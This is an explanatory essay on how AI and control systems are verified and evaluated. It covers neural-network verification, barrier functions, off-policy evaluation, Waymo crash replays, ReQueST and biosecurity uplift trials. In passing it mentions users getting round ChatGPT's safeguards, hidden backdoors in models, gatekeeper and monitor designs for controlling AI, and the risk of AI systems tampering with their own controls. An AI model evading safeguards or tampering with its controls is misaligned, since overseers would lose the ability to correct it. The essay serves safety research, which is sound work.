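Each term is between 0 and 1, so the verifier concludes that *y* is at most 2. If the specification requires *y* to stay below 1.5, the proof fails, even though the two terms are never both positive and so *y* never exceeds 1. The verifier then splits the region at zero. In each half, one of the terms is zero, so *y* is at most 1 and the proof succeeds. Real verifiers calculate tighter ranges and keep splitting until they prove every piece, find an input that breaks the specification, or run out of time.

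The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) acknowledges that loose ranges can cause "stupid mistakes" but says that the approach works well in practice. Because of these mistakes, a verifier without bugs may fail to prove that a safe network is safe, and so exclude it needlessly, but it will not prove that an unsafe network is safe.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers built 45 small networks of 300 neurons each to give its advice. A network takes five numbers that describe an encounter, such as the distance between the aircraft and their speeds, and scores five possible instructions. One property to verify is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not choose the instruction "clear of conflict". A verifier can prove this for every combination of distance,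 angle and speed in a given range, which no finite number of simulated encounters could do.

When researchers first checked ten such properties, some checks took days and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, which covered many kinds of network. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a violation in 1,182.

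The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but in each problem the verifiers only had to determine whether small changes to one picture's pixels could change its label. A proof of this kind does not apply to other pictures.

Verifiers also have bugs. The tool that came fourth in the contest gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while a computer running the network rounds numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope that future contests will require tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

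### Barriers that keep a system inside its limit

A bound on a network's output at one moment doesn't show where the system will end up. This is why the robot that He and colleagues tested could pass its one-step safety check at most positions on its path and still collide.

A *control barrier function* covers the whole future. It assigns a number *h(x)* to every state *x*, and the states with *h(x)* ≥ 0 form the safe set. The controller must always choose commands that satisfy

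dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. This lets *h* fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. If the condition always holds, *h* at time *t* is at least *h(0)*e^(−αt), so a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

For the vessel, engineers might try *h* = 7.5 − *p*, where *p* is the pressure in bar. With α at 0.5 per minute, the pressure may rise by at most 0.25 bar per minute at 7.0 bar, by 0.05 at 7.4, and not at all at 7.5. A *safety filter* can enforce this condition by changing the main controller's commands only when they would break it.

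The guarantee fails if no available command is good enough. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the pressure keeps rising by 0.4 bar after an operator cuts the heat. Once it is climbing fast at 7.4 bar, nothing can hold it below 7.5. A valid barrier therefore has to take into account how fast the pressure is already rising. Such functions are hard to design by hand for complicated machines, so researchers often train a neural network to represent *h*. They then have to check that:

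- no state with *h* ≥ 0 is one that the specification forbids
- at every state in the safe set, at least one available command satisfies the condition, according to the model of how the system moves
- the system starts in the safe set.

The middle check is the hardest. A network may pass it at a million sampled states and fail between two of them, so the verifier has to cover the entire safe set. The 2026 contest included problems of this kind, but the systems had only two to six state variables and the networks only a few thousand parameters. Dividing each variable into 100 intervals produces 10,000 boxes for two variables and a trillion for six. Verifiers divide the space more efficiently than this, but verification still becomes harder as the number of variables grows.

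Simplifying the model makes the proof easier but less informative. Another problem in the contest concerned the stability of a flying quadrotor, and its proposers replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A proof about that network covers the real quadrotor only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

### Working backwards from failure

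*Reachability analysis* is a way to calculate the backward reachable tube, the states from which failure is unavoidable. Let *g(x)* be the system's present distance from the limit. The *value function* is the smallest distance that it will ever reach under the best possible control:

V(x) = max over controls of [min over time of g(x(t))]

If *V* is negative, failure is already unavoidable. Suppose a vessel has a limit of 7.5 bar and its pressure rises another 0.4 bar after the heat goes off. If it is heating at 7.0 bar, *V* is 0.1, because turning the heat off immediately would keep the peak to 7.4 bar. At 7.2 bar, *V* is −0.1. An exact calculation gives the largest possible safe set for the model, but the usual method works on a grid and quickly requires too much computation as variables are added.

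In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trained neural networks to estimate *V* quickly enough for a moving robot to use. *V*, the smallest future distance, can't exceed *g*, the present distance, so *V* equals *g* minus a correction that is never negative. The networks learn only this correction, so however inaccurate they are, they never classify a position inside a detected obstacle as safe.

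The network can still make the correction too small. If the vessel needs a correction of 0.4 bar and the network gives 0.3, the controller will accept heating at 7.2 bar, and the pressure will reach 7.6. Derajić derives no bound on this error and calls the learned functions barrier "candidates". For systems with up to 13 state variables, the training data came from a search through sequences of extreme commands, such as full power or none, instead of from the grid.

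The evidence that the candidates work is empirical. In simulations and in experiments with real ground and flying robots, they prevented collisions better than methods based on geometry or hand-designed rules. These results are a good reason to prefer them for a delivery robot, but they don't show that a violation is impossible.

### Guarantees that allow some failures

*Conformal prediction* can turn tests like these into a mathematical guarantee about probability by measuring a model's errors on fresh cases. Suppose engineers run 99 simulated batches and record the largest amount by which the network overestimated *V* in each. They then subtract the 95th smallest of these 99 errors from all later estimates. If the next batch comes from the same source as those 99, the chance that its error exceeds the correction is at most 5%. Reducing that chance to one in a million would take at least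 999,999 test batches.

The *scenario approach* applies similar reasoning to design. Engineers draw random cases and choose the best settings that keep every case within the limit. Suppose they adjust one setting to keep 3,000 random batches below 7.5 bar. If the design problem is mathematically convex, they can be 95% confident that the next batch has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit, the same bound as for 3,000 batches with no violations. With five settings, the bound rises to about 0.3%, because the extra settings make it easier to fit the sampled cases by luck.

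Both methods assume that future cases come from the same source as the sample. An attacker who searches for an input that causes a failure breaks this assumption. A deterministic proof still holds, because it covers every input in its region.

### A valid proof of the wrong limit

As with the controller described earlier, a proof that the pressure never exceeds 7.5 bar is valid in both worlds but prevents disaster only in world A. The difference between what a specification requires and what is safe is called the *specification gap*.

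Engineers could try to close this gap by proving a stronger specification, that the vessel never bursts. The model would then have to include the vessel's burst pressure. If they enter 8.0 bar, the proof succeeds in both worlds but gives false assurance in world B. If they enter a range from 7.2 to 8.0 bar, the verifier finds a counterexample, such as a vessel with a burst pressure of 7.3 bar running at 7.4 bar. The engineers would have to lower the limit to 7.2 bar before they could prove that the vessel never bursts.

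That failed proof would save the vessel in world B. But the engineers would need evidence from outside the log, such as an X-ray of the weld, to choose 7.2 bar as the bottom of the range.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that developers of the most dangerous AI systems should have to supply quantitative guarantees, mainly because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also hide a backdoor in a model, and testers would find it extremely hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

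Some researchers compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports studying why things fail, but it supports formal proof less strongly, because bridge engineers mostly rely on estimates and generous safety margins.

In one version of the proposal, a powerful AI system submits a plan with a proof that the plan meets a safety specification, rather than acting on the world directly. A simple program called a gatekeeper checks the proof before anything happens. Nobody then has to understand how the AI system works inside. Max Tegmark, one of the co-authors, goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI* and proposes a ban on artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds.

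Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers formally verified that the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software would not fail because of certain internal bugs. They did not prove that the landing would succeed, and a broken transistor could have made it fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

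Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise says the necessary biology is far beyond current science.

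Nora Ammann, another co-author of the original proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be safe to use without being precise. It can put an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact temperature. Such a model is a *sound overapproximation*, which includes everything that could really happen and perhaps much that could not. For the vessel, the range from 7.2 to 8.0 bar is a sound overapproximation provided that it contains the true burst pressure.

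To rule out infection by a virus, Ammann suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. To be safe, this check is stricter than necessary and would also forbid some useful gene therapies. But it would miss another route to harm that Dickson mentions, in which someone uses gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells. An overapproximation is sound only if its designers have included every route to disaster, and they can overlook one, as the engineers who never considered a crack did.

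Steve Omohundro, also a co-author, defends a narrower goal in a comment on Ammann's article. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and engineers would prove that a synthesis machine can't make anything else. This is much more achievable because the machine only has to compare sequences with a list. The board would still have to judge whether the list is safe.

The model may also be wrong in ways that nobody anticipated. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests including that possibility in the guarantee. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model will stay safe in reality for *n* steps with a probability of at least

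(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of 0.1%, the guarantee falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. Engineers could therefore verify short plans and renew the approval often. Ammann also recommends monitors that compare the real system with the model and switch to a cautious backup controller if the two diverge. Engineers then need to prove only that the main controller stays within reach of a state from which the backup can recover.

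Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitors but argues in another comment that they would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee" but not of the design, because a monitor tests the assumption the proof depends on. How useful a monitor is depends on how early the warning comes. The vessel's strain gauge, for example, would give almost no warning in world B.

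Ammann agrees with the other side that natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of a safe chatbot, and that proofs about the weights of large models are out of reach. She sees more promise in power grids, supply chains and software security. The two sides still disagree, largely about how much valuable work an AI system could do if every result had to pass a gatekeeper, and whether developers would accept that restriction while competitors did not.

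### What cheaper proofs change

Formal verification has traditionally required months or years of work by scarce experts. AI systems became much better at writing machine-checked proofs in 2026, which reduces the expert time needed. They can also write the verifiers themselves. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to build the verifier Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came second in the contest that Ladner and colleagues describe, settling only 56 fewer problems than the winner.

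People who can check a proof independently don't have to trust the AI system that wrote it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that people can write a proof checker in a few hundred lines of code. But the contest doesn't yet require tools to supply proofs that can be checked this way, so anyone who relies on Vibecheck's verdicts still has to trust code that an AI system wrote.

When proofs take less work, developers can verify more software and repeat a proof whenever they change the system. The proofs still don't show whether 7.5 bar is the right limit. An AI assistant could suggest that the weld might be cracked, or find cases where two proposed specifications give different results, but someone would still have to X-ray the weld or decide which specification was right.

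Automation also adds a source of error. If an AI system changes the meaning of a requirement when translating it from English into mathematics, a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. People therefore have to read the formal specification carefully, even if they never read the proof.

### What developers can prove about a language model

Nobody can check every possible input to a language model. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token sequences. In the worst case, a verifier that can only query the model would have to try them all. A verifier that can examine the model's internals might avoid this, but it still needs a precise description of the inputs it must cover.

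Developers can prove that a computer ran a model correctly. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system that produces such a proof for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds, though the system doesn't yet handle long answers. Zero-knowledge proofs let a company show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. This could stop a company from secretly replacing a tested model, but a harmful answer can still have a valid proof.

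Researchers can also prove limited facts about individual layers. To interpret what a language model is doing, researchers use simpler networks that stand in for its layers. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves an upper bound, for each layer of GPT-2, on how much such a network can differ from the layer it replaces when words in a sentence are swapped for synonyms. Special training reduced the bound for one layer by about 90%.

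Even after that training, only two or three of the 20 most active features in the interpretation were certain to stay in the top 20 when the words changed. A safety auditor who relies on those features to spot a dangerous request could therefore miss a reworded version. The proofs also treat each layer separately, because the verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

A small filter in front of a language model is easier to verify than the model itself. One set of problems in the 2026 contest used classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, trained on questions about medical advice or about whether the user is talking to a machine. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout a box containing the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. The proof doesn't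 cover the conversion, so a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

Developers can prove properties of the software that limits an AI agent's actions, such as that the agent can't log in to a machine without the right credentials. These proofs do not require understanding the agent, but they depend on the hardware. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the equipment.

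No current method can prove that a frontier model will refuse every request for help with a biological weapon, or that it lacks the knowledge to help. Such a proof would first require a mathematical definition of "help" that accounts for harmless-looking questions, partial answers and what the person asking already knows.

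## Counterfactual evaluation from logs and hypothetical cases

When developers can't prove how a system will behave, they can ask what would have happened if it had been in charge on an earlier occasion. Sometimes they can find the answer in a log of another system's decisions. When they can't, researchers can replay real accidents in simulation with a different driver, or show people hypothetical behaviour and ask them to judge it.

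### Reweighting a log

*Off-policy evaluation* takes a log of decisions from one policy, or way of choosing actions, and estimates how well another policy would have done. It makes the same correction as importance sampling in simulators, but with real outcomes. Each outcome counts in proportion to how much more often the new policy would have taken the same action:

(1/n) Σ [π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)] · rᵢ

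Here *xᵢ* is the situation in log entry *i*, *aᵢ* is the action, *rᵢ* is the outcome, and π is the probability that a policy takes that action in that situation.

Suppose the vessel's operators choose at random between 6.5 and 7.0 bar, and one batch in ten at 7.0 bar spoils. They want to use 3,000 logged batches to estimate the spoilage rate if they always ran at 7.0. Batches at 6.5 bar get a weight of zero. The weight of the others depends on how often the operators chose 7.0:

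| Share of batches at 7.0 bar | Weight of each | Typical error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.8 percentage points |
| 1% | 100 | 5.8 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 18 percentage points |

With a share of 0.1%, the log contains only about three batches at 7.0 bar. There is a 74% chance that none of them spoiled, which would make the estimate zero. One spoiled batch would raise the estimate to 33%.

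Analysts can instead fit a model to the log and use it to predict the outcome of each action. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined the two approaches. For a new policy that always takes the action π(x) in situation *x*, their estimate is

(1/n) Σ { q(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) + 1[aᵢ = π(xᵢ)] / p(aᵢ | xᵢ) · (rᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ)) }

where *q* is the model's prediction, *p* is the old policy's probability, and 1[…] is 1 if the logged action matches the new policy's choice and 0 otherwise. The formula starts from the prediction and corrects it wherever there is a match.

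The combined estimate is called *doubly robust* because it is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right. If both are wrong, its average error is the product of the two errors. Suppose the model overestimates spoilage by 4 percentage points, and the true probability of running at 7.0 bar is 10% lower than the operators think. The model alone would be wrong by 4 points, reweighting alone by 1 point, and the combined estimate by 0.4 points.

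The correction doesn't remove chance variation in the outcomes. With 1% of batches at 7.0 bar, even a perfect model would reduce the typical error only from 5.8 to 5.5 points.

### Pressures missing from the log

All of these methods require coverage, here meaning that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) proposes a stricter condition, a minimum probability for each of those actions, because very small probabilities make the estimates vary widely.

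No batch in the vessel's log ran at 7.2 bar. The old policy's probability of choosing that pressure is zero, so the weight would be 1 divided by 0, which is undefined. A program might not flag the problem, because it calculates weights only for batches in the log. Those weights are all zero, so the program reports a burst rate of zero. That happens to be correct for 7.2 bar, which the vessel survives in both worlds. But the program would report the same rate for 7.4 bar, which bursts the vessel in world B, and for 20 bar.

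The doubly robust formula has no matching batches to correct the model, so it returns the model's prediction. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, call it a "strong and unverifiable assumption" that such a model extrapolates accurately. Analysts sometimes drop the cases that the log doesn't cover, but *DOLCE* (2025) points out that this typically changes the population the estimate describes. For the vessel, the estimate would cover only pressures up to 7.0 bar, and the operators wanted to know about higher pressures.

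Khan and colleagues instead calculate the highest and lowest values consistent with the log. If a new policy runs one batch in ten at 7.2 bar, those batches could add anything from 0 to 10 percentage points to the overall burst rate. To narrow the range, they assume, much as in SafeOpt, that the average outcome can't change faster than some rate *L*. They apply this limit to differences between cases that receive the same action, but an engineer could apply it to differences in pressure.

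To conclude that a batch at 7.2 bar has at most a one-in-a-million chance of bursting, the operators would have to assume that the chance rises by no more than five in a million per bar. The calculation at least shows how strong an assumption they need. If the vessel always bursts at the same pressure, the chance jumps from 0 to 1 there, and no limit *L* on the rise per bar is correct.

Developers can calculate the exact probability that each version of a language model gives a particular answer, which is useful for off-policy evaluation. But the weights can become very large for long answers, because each weight is the product of the ratios between the new and old versions' probabilities for every token. If the new version is 5% more likely than the old one to choose each of 500 tokens, the answer gets a weight of about 39 billion. If the old version refused every request of some kind, the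 log contains no evidence of what users would do with an answer.

### Replaying fatal crashes with another driver

Accident records include cases in which somebody crossed the boundary, which a safe log lacks. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They excluded those with missing records, unsuitable vehicles or roads outside Waymo's service conditions, which left 72. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing what the reconstructions were for.

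The researchers then put Waymo's software in control of one vehicle at a time. In 52 simulations, it replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash, and it avoided all 52 collisions, mostly by stopping at red lights, staying in lane, and the like. In 39 others, it replaced the driver who had to respond to such a move. It avoided 32 of those collisions and made four less severe. The remaining three, in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, were unchanged.

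A car that keeps to the speed limit may reach a junction later than the original driver did and miss the other vehicle. Scanlon and colleagues therefore adjusted the timing so that the two would collide if the Waymo car took no evasive action. This makes the test harder, but the results then show how the software handles a similar conflict, not what would have happened in the original one.

They also had to assume how the other driver would respond to a car that behaved differently. In their simulations the other driver did not react, even if the real one had braked or swerved. They call this assumption generally conservative, since real drivers often try to avoid a crash. But a driver who does not react is also easier to predict. In one head-on case, the Waymo car avoided the crash by moving to the right within its lane, and a real driver might have swerved the same way.

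The reconstructions also left out most of the surrounding traffic, so a car that braked hard was at no risk of being hit from behind. Each crash had essentially one reconstruction, and some of the avoided collisions were close enough that small differences in speed or position could have changed the result. I trust the 52 avoided collisions more than the 32, because a car that stops at a red light doesn't depend on anyone else's reaction.

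The comparison is also with drivers who had been in a fatal crash, and many other people might have done better. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by adding a model of a sober human who always watches the hazard. In 16 reconstructed conflicts, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and the model human prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model human. No real person is always that attentive, so the standard is demanding, but the result suggests that much of the original benefit came from paying attention.

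The result can also depend on when the replay begins. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a tall SUV in Santa Monica. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, while an attentive human driver, as modeled by Waymo, would have hit the child at about 14. The safety specialist Phil Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this comparison starts when the child becomes visible. The crash happened near a school at drop-off time, with other children and double-parked cars around, so a careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared.

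The difference could be decisive because stopping distance under steady braking depends on the square of the speed. The Waymo car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour. Since 17² − 6² = 253, the same braking would have stopped a car travelling at 15 miles per hour. By the same arithmetic, Waymo's model human would have stopped from 9 miles per hour. Waymo's model can therefore be right about reaction times without showing that the car drove more safely than a careful person would have.

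Replaying human crashes is also unlikely to reveal mistakes that humans rarely make. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, and the company issued a software fix in 2025. In November 2026, the US road-safety regulator opened a query into whether the fix had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so even a complete crash record would not have shown the problem.

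The vessel's engineers could test their controller against records of other vessels that burst, and might learn from those records to check for cracked welds. Testers of AI agents can do something similar by replaying edited transcripts, but nobody can reconstruct a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

### Asking people about behaviour that never happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that needs no past violations. An agent first learns a model of how its environment responds to actions. It uses the model to generate imagined sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, the agent generates new sequences, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. The agent acts in the real environment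 only after this process ends.

The program looks for four kinds of sequence:

- ones on which the networks disagree, because a label would teach them most
- ones that they rate highly, to catch bad behaviour that they mistake for good
- ones that they rate as worst, to collect more examples of danger
- ones unlike anything the person has already labelled.

To find a sequence τ, it maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

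where *J* measures one of these four qualities, *p* is how likely the sequence is under the learned model, and λ sets how much realism matters. A low λ lets the program ask about strange situations, while a high one keeps it close to what it has seen.

In one test, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal without entering a trap. It trained in the corner far from the trap, then started the test in the corner near it. ReQueST learned to identify every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that used feedback only on behaviour in the training environment did not learn about any unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

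This was an easy test of the imagination step, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the model of movement by hand and the program could query any position on the map. A low λ was essential, because realistic moves from the training corner would rarely have reached the trap. In a car-racing game, by contrast, unrealistic images were hard to interpret, and the method worked best when it kept to sequences that were possible under its model. The "users" in all these experiments were programs that already had the correct labels, so the results show that ReQueST generates useful questions but not that people can answer them.

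*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach with real people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated arena with apples to collect and an edge to avoid. A neural network was trained on their recordings to generate video of what an agent would see. Contractors then spent ten hours watching generated clips and drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing from moment to moment.

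The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. A standard learning program collected all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before learning not to. Across versions of the arena, ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer violations during training, all of them mistakes the contractors made while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed these mistakes from the data and repeated the whole process, the agent was about as safe, even though it had no recordings of falls to learn from.

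Unlike CF-KKT, which also uses imagined alternatives, ReQueST depends on a labeller's judgement instead of the experts' skill.

### Hazards that the labeller or the generator misses

The contractors already knew the hazard. Their instructions told them to give the lowest score as soon as the agent got close to the edge. The experiment therefore shows that people can communicate a limit they know about, but it doesn't test whether they can discover an unknown one.

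Suppose a program shows the vessel's engineers an imagined batch at 7.4 bar. The program learned from a log without any bursts, so the vessel holds in the imagined batch. The engineers believe the vessel is sound, so they label the batch safe. In world B they are wrong, and asking ten more engineers with the same belief would not help.

Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that ReQueST relies on people recognising danger, and that future AI systems might tamper with their own controls in ways that people cannot recognise. ReQueST also relies to some extent on visible states just short of danger, which some tasks lack. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor looks safe until it lets go.

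The labeller also never sees what the generator leaves out. Rahtz and colleagues found that the clips did not necessarily represent the situations the agent would later meet. The generated video could also blur, and apples appeared and disappeared. Contractors were instructed to score a clip 0 if it was too blurry to follow, the same score as for an uneventful view of a wall, so any danger hidden by the blur would have counted as harmless. A more cautious rule would treat "I can't tell" as unsafe, or at least keep it as a separate answer.

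Ideally, developers would check the finished agent by running it in the learned simulation, but the generated video wasn't accurate enough for that. Rahtz and colleagues instead chose some settings based on how well agents performed in the environment that stood in for the real world. They note that this would not be possible for a real task.

Testers can measure part of the problem by mixing reconstructed accidents into the clips. If labellers recognised the danger in all 60 randomly chosen accidents, the 3/*n* rule would put their miss rate for accidents of that kind at no more than 5%. That bound would not cover kinds of accident that nobody has recorded.

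For language models, biologists could read hypothetical answers and judge which ones would help someone build a weapon. They might miss an important detail or overestimate instructions that would fail in a laboratory. A hypothetical answer can also be as dangerous as a real one, unlike an imagined fall from a cliff. If the program generates working instructions for making a pathogen so that an expert can label them unsafe, the developer has to keep those instructions from everyone else.

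## Proxy tasks for the dangerous capabilities of frontier models

An expert who reads a model's answers can only estimate what somebody else could do with them. Evaluators must not test this directly by giving the model to people who want to build a biological weapon or shut down a hospital's computers. Instead, they use proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks used to predict performance on dangerous ones.

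Engineers have a good proxy test for whether a pressure vessel will burst in use. They fill the vessel with cold water and raise the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so it stores little energy, and a vessel that fails during the test splits and leaks instead of exploding. At 7.5 bar, the vessel in world A would hold, while the cracked weld in world B would give way at about 7.3 bar and leak. Engineers trust this test because they know that the stress in the wall depends on the pressure, whatever fluid exerts it. They also know how the test differs from real use. Hot steel is weaker than cold steel, for instance, so they raise the test pressure to compensate.

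Nobody has a comparable theory linking the ability to answer biology questions to the ability to build a weapon. Evaluators have therefore tried proxies that vary in realism, from written questions to attacks on simulated networks. More realistic proxies require fewer assumptions but cost more, and the most realistic can be dangerous themselves.

### Expert question sets

The most distant proxy is a written test. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. o3 answered about 44% of the questions correctly, while experts who could search the internet averaged 22%.

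Developers can cheaply repeat such a test for every new model. But a novice who wanted to cause harm would also have to know what to ask, notice when an answer was wrong, and do the physical work.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how well novices do when they put the questions to a model themselves. They gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks that need only a computer. Some novices could use language models, and the others had only the internet. The usual way to compare such groups is the *uplift ratio*:

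U = performance with the model / performance without it

The ratio was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), where 1 would mean that the model made no difference. Four of the task sets also had scores from experts using only the internet, and novices with models beat those experts on three of the four.

The models often did even better alone than the novices did with their help, which shows why Vaccaro and colleagues recommend always testing the model by itself, as well as people with and without it. The novices weren't getting all they could from the models, so a better interface or more practice might raise the ratio even if the models didn't improve.

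### Harmless laboratory procedures

Evaluators can get closer to the physical work by choosing harmless procedures that share skills with dangerous ones. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) used molecular cloning, a routine way of copying pieces of DNA. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard protocol, scientists carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to propose more. The final version was 79 times as efficient as the original.

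This is stronger evidence than a test score, because the changes had to work in the lab. But it covers only one protocol, and trained scientists carried it out, so it shows what a model can add to expert work and is little evidence of how much one would help novices. It is also hard to translate into risk, because making the cloning step 79 times as efficient would not help a project held up by the lack of some other skill.

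Another approach is to test everyday laboratory judgement. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. Real laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which test questions based on published figures may leave out.

### Trials of novices in a laboratory

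A controlled trial can include the person as well as the model. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, most of which compared people with and without a model. The uplift ratios they could report ranged from 0.94 to 2.5. Four of the nine evaluations did not say how many people took part, and only one made its data public. The ratio also depended on the task. For Claude Opus 4, it was 2.5 when participants drafted plans and 1.82 on a task about reconstructing a virus.

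*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial with hands-on work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with was harmless.

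Participants received safety training but no protocols, and they had to work out which materials to use. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The people judging the results did not know which participants had used a model. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance: whether a participant finished the three core tasks.

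| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Finished the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Finished the cell culture task, among those who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Four people with models succeeded on the main outcome, compared with five in the internet group, who had no models. The uplift ratio was therefore 0.79, but it is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If three fewer people in the internet group had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 2.

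The trial was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. But it would more likely than not have missed a doubling. So the result is good evidence that those models don't have a very large effect on that workflow, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

People who used the models did slightly better on other measures. They finished the cell culture task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 procedural steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups nevertheless named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

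Novices with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks but hardly more successful in the laboratory. The two studies show that evaluators can't assume an uplift ratio measured on one proxy will hold on another. Because the studies used different people, models and tasks, they don't measure precisely how much of the benefit is lost in the laboratory.

### Why the novices failed

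Some people concluded from the trial that novices lacked *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that comes from doing laboratory work. Others thought the models weren't good enough yet. Better models would quickly make the result out of date if bad advice was the main obstacle, but would change it less if the obstacle was a lack of practical skill.

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They examined whether participants chose the right materials for the cloning task, a step that could be completed entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21%) later succeeded in the laboratory, which made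 hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

However, many of those 56 had ordered several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on step was 41% when measured against those 29. That may overstate how well the others would have done, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, wrong choices clearly explain many of the failures, and in the transcripts the models often gave wrong advice. That fits o3's score of 44% on the virology questions, since a novice can't easily tell which answers are wrong.

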